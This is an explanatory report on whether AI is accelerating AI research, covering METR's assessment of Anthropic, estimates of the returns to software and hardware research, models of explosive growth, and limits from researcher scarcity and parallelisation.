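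Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

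*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the view that a shortage of experiments or human judgement will soon stop the acceleration.

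Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, and says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

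Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. By November, Anthropic's S-1 filing stated that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as a doubling of the pace, plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

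A rough calculation suggests treating the doubling with some caution. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows at least fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together multiply effective compute by 12 each year. Scores on the index have risen roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling their pace would require 144-fold growth a year (12 times 12). If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold a year, more than three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Kwa's estimate of researchers' output implies a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

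With METR's lower figure of 1.4, efficiency would have to improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, so the two kinds of evidence nearly agree. Anthropic's agents may also have become much more useful between June, the end of the period Kwa studied, and October. A third possibility is that scores have risen faster than general ability. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

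### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The pace of progress can double without continuing to rise. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that AI was not yet adding enough to research for acceleration to sustain itself. In their calculation, that happens only if the product of three quantities is greater than one.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort, meaning people, experiments and AI labour together, rises by 1 per cent. It is estimated at one, on the assumption that efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year. Greater efficiency improves capability by raising effective compute. In a comparison of many models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6.5 points when effective compute grew by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on the scale of natural logarithms), or about 4.5 points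 per doubling.

Nobody has measured the remaining quantity, which is how much one extra point adds to research effort. For the product to exceed one, each point must add more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent. This is because a gain of one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency and, with returns of one, a company then needs roughly 15 per cent more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Progress continues at a steady rate if the better model adds exactly that much effort, and speeds up if it adds more.

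The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point is only about 26 days of progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have to become 15 per cent more productive when its staff switched to the newer model.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gain of 9 per cent a point implied by Anthropic's poll. They get the 9 per cent by spreading the fourfold uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and assuming that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start.

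The threshold of 15 per cent depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and each would give a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent |
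| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

The tenfold estimate covers every kind of software improvement, while the threefold one covers only the main phase of training. If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because companies are using many more agents. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. The calculation also treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, which is doubtful if some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

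The 9 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. It relies on staff's estimates of their own output, which is only part of research effort, since research also takes experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a fourfold rise in researchers' output becomes a 2.1-fold rise in research, or about 5 per cent a point. If output rose only 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimates, the same exponent would give about 3 per cent. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16-point rise is based on Opus 4.8's score, so the gain per point would be smaller still if Mythos Preview scores higher. The starting point matters less. Even if AI had been making engineers a fifth less productive in early 2025, the 9 per cent would rise only to about 11 per cent.

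Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain from what companies spend. A company that divides its budget sensibly will buy agent time until another dollar of it is worth as much as another dollar spent on people or experiments. If agents take up 10 per cent of the research budget, 1 per cent more AI labour then adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort. From older studies, they estimate that one extra point on the index is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. For a point to add 15 per cent to research effort, agents would have to take up about half of all R&D spending at the top of that range, and practically all of it at the bottom. Companies could calculate their own share without running trials, but they do not publish it.

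The gain per point may be growing, which an average over all 16 points would hide. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do much of their work. If uplift rose from nothing to 1.5 times over the first ten points and then to four times over the last six, the average gain per point would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last six points would have added nearly 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

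Anthropic's code figures give some idea of whether this has happened. Kwa's square-root rule implies that researchers' output had risen to about 1.6 times its old level by the end of 2025 and to 2.8 times by the second quarter of 2026. If the 16 points came at a steady rate, each point added about 5 per cent to researchers' output in the earlier period and more than 9 per cent in the later one. But if the models improved twice as fast in the later period, as METR estimates, more of the points came then, and each point added about 7 per cent in both periods. Progress at Anthropic would then have sped up without each improvement in its models becoming more useful for producing the next.

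## How much progress extra research effort buys in software and in hardware

AI research can keep speeding up on its own only if the extra work done by better models outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a return to research of one, meaning that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. Estimates for AI software range from below one to about four, and those for computer chips are around five or higher.

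### A model of how ideas are produced

Most of these estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Economists have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware, crops and medicines. It gives the speed at which a technology improves:

rate of improvement = θ × effort^λ × level^(1 − β)

The level is how good the technology already is, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

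The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by the level, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ × effort^λ ÷ level^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the yearly percentage improvement from the same team halves each time the technology's performance doubles.

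The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. They are easy to estimate for a technology that improves at a steady percentage rate. Growing effort must then exactly cancel growing difficulty, so r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. If performance doubles every two years and effort doubles every four, r is 2.

### When software supplies its own researchers

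In most fields, research effort depends on how many people employers can hire. If AI did all the research on AI software, effort would instead rise in proportion to the software's own efficiency level, and the growth rate would be proportional to level^(λ − β). Growth would speed up if λ were larger than β, that is, if r were above one.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is 0.5. After the first doubling there are twice as many researchers, which alone would double the growth rate, but further improvements are harder to find, and this divides the rate by 1.4 (2 to the power 0.5). Growth is therefore 1.4 times as fast as before, and the second doubling takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, then β is 2 and the added difficulty divides the growth rate by four, so growth is half as fast as before, even with twice as many researchers.

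| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

When r is 2, the intervals between doublings add up to 41 months even if the doublings continue forever, so the formula predicts infinite progress in about three and a half years. A parallelisation penalty makes the changes in doubling time smaller but doesn't reverse them. For instance, if r is 2 and λ is 0.5, the second doubling takes about 10 months.

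The returns determine whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is at the start. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that it would double every month or two once AI could do all the research. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in slightly under a year. If the returns were 3, the first four doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and 8 days.

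### A million-fold gain for 18 times the effort

Computer chips are the best-known case of high returns to research effort. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman described a period in which the computation a dollar could buy rose a million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computation per dollar for about 4.2 doublings of effort, or nearly 5 doublings for each doubling of effort.

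The 18-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of Moore's law, the long-running trend for the density of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The study found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Twenty doublings at two years each span the 40 years from the early 1970s to the early 2010s, so Shulman's two figures are consistent. They don't measure quite the same thing, because a chip can become denser without becoming cheaper to the same degree.

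Bloom and colleagues present this history as bad news because a chip researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to the yearly percentage gain as one did in the early 1970s. They report similar declines everywhere they looked. Shulman accepts the decline but asks what would have happened if the chips had been doing the research. With a million times as much computation, the industry could have run a million times as many AI researchers. It needed only 18 times as many to keep Moore's law going, so it would have had about 55,000 times the labour required.

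Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson, based on research spending instead of the number of researchers. Over the long run, the cost of computing halved about seven times with each doubling of the total ever spent on research. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. Both numbers may be somewhat too high, according to the report.

With returns of 5, chip research could speed up even if AI supplied only a modest part of the effort. It might not speed up sooner than software research, though, because a factory has to make the new chips first.

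### Estimates for software

Software has no record as long or as consistent as Moore's law, so estimates depend more on the method. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four methods. The simplest divides one growth rate by the other, as in the chip calculation, and gives only a rough answer. Linear regression estimates λ and β from a series of observations and works well if there are enough of them.

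Erdil and his co-authors use two methods of their own that allow for irregular progress. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became more efficient in small steps after 2013 and then improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. The researchers therefore treat progress as a random process with a general trend, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. When data are plentiful, they look for the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. When data are scarce, they start from a plausible range for each and use the data to narrow it.

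For computer chess, this work put the returns at 0.83, which would be too low to sustain an acceleration. Forethought quotes higher estimates by Epoch AI for most other fields, including reinforcement learning and two standard kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Tadepalli lists later estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
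|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | not given |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
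| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, several sources | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but of the ranges given, only the one for language models is entirely above one. Language models are also the most relevant field, because companies use them as researchers. But the estimates are not independent, because several use the same data on computer vision and many come from the same small group of people.

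Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. Each year, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, a ratio of 4. But Forethought tells readers to be especially sceptical of this number, because nearly half of the families hardly improved and programmers are a poor proxy for people who invent algorithms.

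Eth and Davidson's best guess for the returns to AI software research was between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because they made two upward adjustments. Measures of training efficiency leave out methods that can be added after training, such as fine-tuning, which might raise the returns by up to a factor of two. They also count only gains in reaching old abilities with less computing power, and including new abilities might raise the returns by another factor of two. A third adjustment lowers the estimate. Past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments, and without that growth Eth and Davidson would cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. All three adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to move the estimate across the dividing line.

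How far the returns are above one also matters. In the simple model with λ equal to 1, returns of 1.89 mean that software would have to improve about 130-fold before progress became ten times as fast. With returns of 1.26, it would have to improve about 70,000-fold, and with Tadepalli's 1.07, about 2,000 trillion-fold. Returns of 1.07 meet the condition for an explosion, but in practice progress would look very much like steady growth.

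Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result depends on a fast start as well as high returns. If the first doubling took 12 months, as in the earlier example, a tenfold speed-up would take a little over three years even with returns of 1.9.

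### How fast algorithms improve

One reason people disagree about returns is that nobody knows how fast AI software is improving. Published estimates of the rate run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different things. The table shows the returns each rate implies if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, as staff numbers at leading companies have, or fivefold, as it might if AI agents add a lot of labour.

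| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement | Returns if effort grows 2.4-fold | Returns if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Main phase of training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Main phase of training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Cost of running a model | 3.2-fold | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| All software (lower estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 0.8 |
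| All software (higher estimate) | 10-fold | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The widely used figure of threefold progress a year comes from a study of 231 language models by Epoch AI. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range from 4.5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to progress of 1.8-fold to more than sixfold a year.

Researchers know less about recent models because companies no longer publish how much computation they use for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider estimates of this computation uncertain for all models since 2024. This particularly affects the two figures for all software, because reasoning models and most large-scale post-training date from this period. If outsiders think a company used half as much computation as it did, they will credit its algorithms with progress that came from its chips.

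The computation needed to run a model is closer to the quantity used in the theory than the computation needed to train one, because it directly determines how many AI researchers a company can run. When training takes half as much computation, the company can train a larger model, but nobody has measured how many extra researchers the larger model is equivalent to. In image recognition, at least, both kinds of efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months. OpenAI found that the computation needed to run the best systems fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the computation needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

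Tadepalli therefore gives most attention to the 3.2-fold figure for running costs. It comes from the prices of models that anyone can download and run, compared at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions and corrected for cheaper hardware. Prices are easy to observe, but they can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the plausible range is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. An informal analysis quoted by Forethought found that running costs were halving every 3.6 months, or falling tenfold a year, but it did not correct for better hardware or lower profit margins.

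In Tadepalli's simulations, whether AI progress accelerated depended more on the speed of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Knowing that speed exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. AI progress accelerated in 85 per cent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

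The tenfold figure cannot simply replace the threefold one in these calculations. If it includes gains from better training data, the measure of research effort should include the people who produced that data, many of whom are contractors and do not appear in a company's headcount. Counting the gains from their data but not their work would overstate the returns.

The fivefold column also needs care, because dividing one growth rate by the other is valid only when both have been steady for some time. A company that doubled its research effort last month would not expect to see the results yet, so a sudden, large increase in AI labour would make the returns look worse than they are.

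### What counts as research effort

Most of the software estimates measure effort by counting people. But companies have also been buying more computing power for experiments, so these estimates credit researchers with discoveries that also depended on chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Suppose a company spends equally on researchers and experiments, its staff grows 2.4-fold a year, and its experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips. Its total effort then grows 2.8-fold a year. If its algorithms improve threefold a year, the returns are 1.06, compared with 1.25 from headcount alone.

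A fixed stock of chips would reduce the returns to research labour further. If researchers and experiments have equal weight in research effort, doubling the researchers without adding experiments raises total effort by only 41 per cent, so the returns to labour alone would be about 0.53. This figure would be higher if better algorithms made experiments cheaper.

Errors in counting people can also push the estimate up. In 2023, Shulman compared software efficiency, which was doubling in less than a year, with the number of people and papers in the field, which took several years to double. If "several" means at least three, the returns are above 3. Tadepalli's rate of software progress is similar, but he compares it with staff numbers at leading companies, which double about every ten months, and gets returns close to 1.

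Erdil and colleagues describe a choice between broad and narrow measures of research effort. For a chess program, a narrow measure would count only the people developing the best programs, and a broad one would count everyone working on game-playing software. Narrow measures often grow much faster in a young field because they start from small numbers.

Neither company headcounts nor a worldwide count of researchers is clearly the right measure of research effort in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic use ideas from universities and from each other, and hiring a professor raises a company's headcount without adding to the number of researchers in the world. This suggests that company headcounts make returns look too low. But a worldwide count includes many people who adapt existing models for businesses and never try to improve them.

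Bloom and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose which technologies to study. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but gave up because they could not add up all the research effort behind it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. AI software may be a similar case. Shulman himself warned that part of what people call software progress comes from having more chips.

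The data also provide little evidence about how progress responds to a change in effort. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of effort should, at a minimum, explain the history of progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect. They report that no available measure passes this test often. Measures could fail it even if research drives progress, because effort and performance have both risen fairly steadily, and two steady trends look the same whether or not one causes the other. To tell whether effort causes progress, researchers would need to see effort rise or fall sharply and then measure what happened to progress.

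AI agents may soon provide such a test. If a company's research effort started growing several times faster but its algorithms kept improving at the old rate for years, the true returns would be lower than most estimates suggest. Only the company could measure both rates, because outsiders can't see its algorithms or how much of its computing goes to agents.

### Combining software, hardware and the economy

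With returns to software research of about one, it is uncertain whether AI progress would accelerate through software alone, but AI could also help to design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

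The technological part of this condition is simple when there are only two fields. Better chips and better software both increase the amount of AI labour, and AI labour does part of the research in each field. Say that research is 20 per cent automated if 1 per cent more AI labour raises the total research effort by 0.2 per cent. Growth is then explosive if

(share of hardware research automated × hardware returns) + (share of software research automated × software returns) > 1.

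Suppose that AI labour grows by 10 per cent, that hardware research is 20 per cent automated, and that the returns to hardware research are 5. Research effort on chips rises by 2 per cent, which eventually makes chips 10 per cent better. The better chips can run 10 per cent more AI labour, the same increase that started the loop. With more than 20 per cent automation, each increase would be larger than the last.

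If software returns are 1, automating software research alone has to reach about 100 per cent to have the same effect. If AI automates both kinds of research equally, about 17 per cent is enough. The same 10 per cent increase in AI labour then raises effort in each field by 1.7 per cent, which makes chips a little over 8 per cent better and software a little under 2 per cent better. These thresholds depend on the estimates of the returns:

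| Hardware returns | Software returns | Hardware research alone | Software research alone | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 5 | 2 | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 per cent | impossible | 18 per cent |
| 2.5 | 1 | 40 per cent | 100 per cent | 29 per cent |

Hardware returns are so high that the dispute about software returns hardly affects the threshold for automating both, but the dispute matters a great deal for what software could do on its own, and so for what could happen before new chips arrive.

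An automation share of 17 per cent is more demanding than it sounds. It means that research effort keeps rising by 0.17 per cent for every extra 1 per cent of AI labour, even after AI labour has grown a thousandfold, not that AI performs 17 per cent of the tasks. Tasks that still need people make this hard to sustain, but Davidson and colleagues find that these tasks do not prevent an explosion as long as automation advances fast enough.

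The economic loop, in which the extra output from more capable AI pays for more chips and research, also adds to growth. The simple condition can include these chip purchases. Suppose 1 per cent more AI labour raises output by 0.1 per cent, and companies buy chips in proportion to output. The number of chips then rises by 0.1 per cent, so research has to supply only the remaining 0.9 per cent. The threshold falls from 20 to 18 per cent for hardware research alone, and from 100 to 90 per cent for software research alone.

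This loop is still weak across the whole economy because AI has so far added little to measured output. It is stronger within a single company such as Anthropic, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and achieves 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. In reality, it would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the model leaves out.

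Under the simple condition, fully automating software research is just enough for steady growth if software returns are 1. Automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.25, and if ordinary production adds 0.05, the total is 1.3. The total would still reach 1 if software returns were only 0.7. Small amounts of automation elsewhere can therefore make software progress accelerate when it would otherwise have slowed.

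The assumption about software research is much stronger than the one about other sectors. The six years would start from a point that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet reached. The simulation also assumes that recent trends are a good guide to a period when research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

### Returns near physical limits

The returns to research on any technology fall to zero when it reaches a physical limit. The model includes no such limit and holds λ and β constant forever, although the million-fold improvement in chips came while transistors still had a long way to shrink.

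Shulman thought that returns in hardware had already fallen as Moore's law neared its end. The decline was smaller than he might have expected, because research effort had also been growing more slowly, along with performance. If the returns have fallen from 5 to 2.5, AI would need to automate 40 per cent of hardware research, instead of 20 per cent, to start an explosion through hardware alone. Chip designers can also improve performance without smaller transistors, for example through the less precise arithmetic that AI models now use. But this has a limit too, because some models already use 4-bit numbers, which can't shrink much further.

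Nobody knows how close software is to its limit. Forethought argues that the limit is probably well beyond the first AI systems able to do all AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is no reason to think human ability is close to the maximum. Companies will also probably train such systems with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that software has room to improve, but it does not show that the returns will stay above one, since improvements can become very hard to find long before they run out.

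The timing of automation also matters if the returns are above one now and gradually falling. AI that can do all the research is then more likely to cause an explosion if it arrives soon, before people have found most of the easier improvements.

Even a fairly close limit on software efficiency would leave room for a large speed-up. Suppose that software on a fixed stock of chips could become only 100 times as efficient, and that returns stayed at 2 until it got there. If efficiency initially doubled in 12 months, software would reach the limit in about three years, and by then it would be improving ten times as fast as at the start. With returns of 1, the same improvement would take more than six and a half years, and the pace would never increase.

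## How the limited supply of human researchers affects the pace

As long as people do most of the research, AI companies can increase their research effort only by hiring more people and buying more chips. Spending on chips has grown faster than staff numbers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Staff numbers at the two companies have roughly doubled or tripled each year.

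### Staff numbers and pay

The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts longer-term headcount growth at 2.4 times a year for Anthropic, 2 times for OpenAI and 1.4 times for Google DeepMind. Anthropic has kept up its pace since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, which works out at 2.7 times a year. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026.

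Research teams may be growing more slowly than these totals. OpenAI was hiring as part of a push to sell more to businesses, and an Epoch AI study of job postings found that AI companies increasingly wanted technical staff to help clients deploy AI.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, and takes them as evidence that a shortage of talent limits AI companies. Average pay is also high. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion that quarter, or $107,000 per worker each month. That is nearly $1.3 million a year for each employee, including those who do no research, and much of it is in shares.

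There is less evidence of a shortage of chip engineers, apart from Shulman's remark that Nvidia would find it hard to hire thousands more. Epoch AI's study counted 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has trouble filling them. However, AI companies that design their own chips need many of the same people as Nvidia.

### When extra money goes into wages

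If the number of researchers is fixed, doubling an industry's spending on them doubles their pay and produces no extra research. If 1 per cent higher pay attracts 0.5 per cent more researchers, doubling spending raises pay by 59 per cent and the number of researchers by only 26 per cent.

Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for defence-related specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, so some of the extra money raises wages instead of buying more research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the government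 gets only two-thirds of the extra research it expects. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, which displaced some private research.

Something similar may be happening in AI. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were almost six times those of a year earlier. If its staff grew 2.7-fold in that time, the average cost of an employee roughly doubled, and headcount, to which Anthropic attributes the increase, would explain less than half of it. The rest may not be due to scarcity, because most of the increase was in share-based pay, which can become more expensive as a company's value rises.

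Goolsbee's result applies more directly to the whole field than to a single company. When Anthropic hires a researcher from OpenAI, Anthropic gets more research done, but the total number of AI researchers stays the same. AI companies also spend a much smaller share of their money on people than the research employers he studied. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, so higher wages can absorb only part of any increase in its budget.

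Higher pay should eventually bring more people into the field, but only if universities can train them. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, criticised American policy for increasing companies' demand for scientists without checking that the education system would supply them. Even if universities respond well, a student who starts a doctorate today will finish only after several more generations of AI models have come out.

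### A move that can happen only once

AI companies have grown much faster than universities could train new researchers because they have recruited people from other fields. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman gave physicists and computer scientists from other specialities as examples. He called this shift of people and money into AI "a one-time thing." As AI takes up a larger share of all research, fewer people remain to recruit. Once this shift ends, the research workforce can grow only about as fast as the population, and research budgets only about as fast as the economy.

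*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts that staff growth will not run into hard limits before 2033. But if OpenAI has 8,000 employees at the end of 2026 and its staff keeps doubling every year, it will have about 500,000 by the end of 2032. It might be able to hire that many people, but they seem very unlikely to be as good at AI research as its current staff.

Because improvements keep getting harder to find, progress would slow considerably if this growth ended before AI could do the research. Tadepalli's figures, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers 2.4-fold, give a rough example. Assuming no parallelisation penalty, they imply returns to research of about one. If staff numbers suddenly stopped growing, the researchers would then add the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency would rise by 92 per cent in the first year, 48 per cent in the second,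 20 per cent in the fifth and 10 per cent in the tenth. If the workforce later grew by 2 per cent a year, efficiency growth would also settle at about 2 per cent.

This example leaves out the growing supply of chips for experiments, which would reduce the slowdown for a while. But spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy forever either. Shulman therefore thought in 2023 that advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in the following ten years than in any later decade of the century. If the current surge of people and money failed to produce AI that could take over the research, the next comparable increase would take decades.

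### From 10,000 researchers to a million

The scarcity of researchers makes it especially valuable to automate their work. If companies could easily hire a million excellent researchers, AI would only save them money on salaries. Because they can't, AI would give them research they could not otherwise buy at any realistic price. In the earlier example, doubling the wage bill brought only 26 per cent more researchers, whereas doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers would bring 100 per cent more.

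Shulman imagined replacing the 10,000 or so people who design chips at Nvidia with the equivalent of a million. The same jump in AI research would multiply the workforce by 100, but how much it would speed up progress depends on λ, the exponent that describes the parallelisation penalty. The immediate pace rises by 100 to the power λ:

| λ | Increase in pace | Time needed for a year's progress at the old pace |
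|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 4 days |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 3 months |

These figures depend on AI researchers being as good as the people they replace and having enough computing power for their experiments. The figures also apply only at the start, since ideas become harder to find as research advances.

Published guesses about the penalty vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technology in general and calculates that, if research effort grew fivefold a year, a decade would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that if an AI company had ten times as many researchers, its yearly efficiency gains might become ten times as large, which the essay considers unlikely, or they might only double, or increase by 20 per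 cent. These outcomes correspond to λ values of 1, 0.3 and 0.08.

A low λ makes the initial jump smaller, but progress can still accelerate from there if the returns to research are above one, since estimates of the returns already include a constant penalty. But the penalty may get worse when the workforce is much larger than any in the historical record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this could happen if a growing population of AI researchers starts with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to share.

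Companies can avoid some of the penalty by running AI researchers faster instead of running more of them. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the original workforce is 10,000. Expanding it to a million researchers working at human speed raises the pace fourfold. A workforce of 50,000 researchers who each think 20 times as fast provides the same total labour. If thinking is all that research requires, this smaller workforce raises the pace 32-fold, because the 20-fold gain from speed multiplies the 1.6-fold gain from having five times as many researchers.

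### A ceiling on simultaneous research

The standard formula implies that, with any λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this cannot be right. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

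Trammell proposes that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. He calls tools that raise this limit "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of a factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. His example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If a company has more researchers than its tools can coordinate, the extra ones add nothing until the tools improve.

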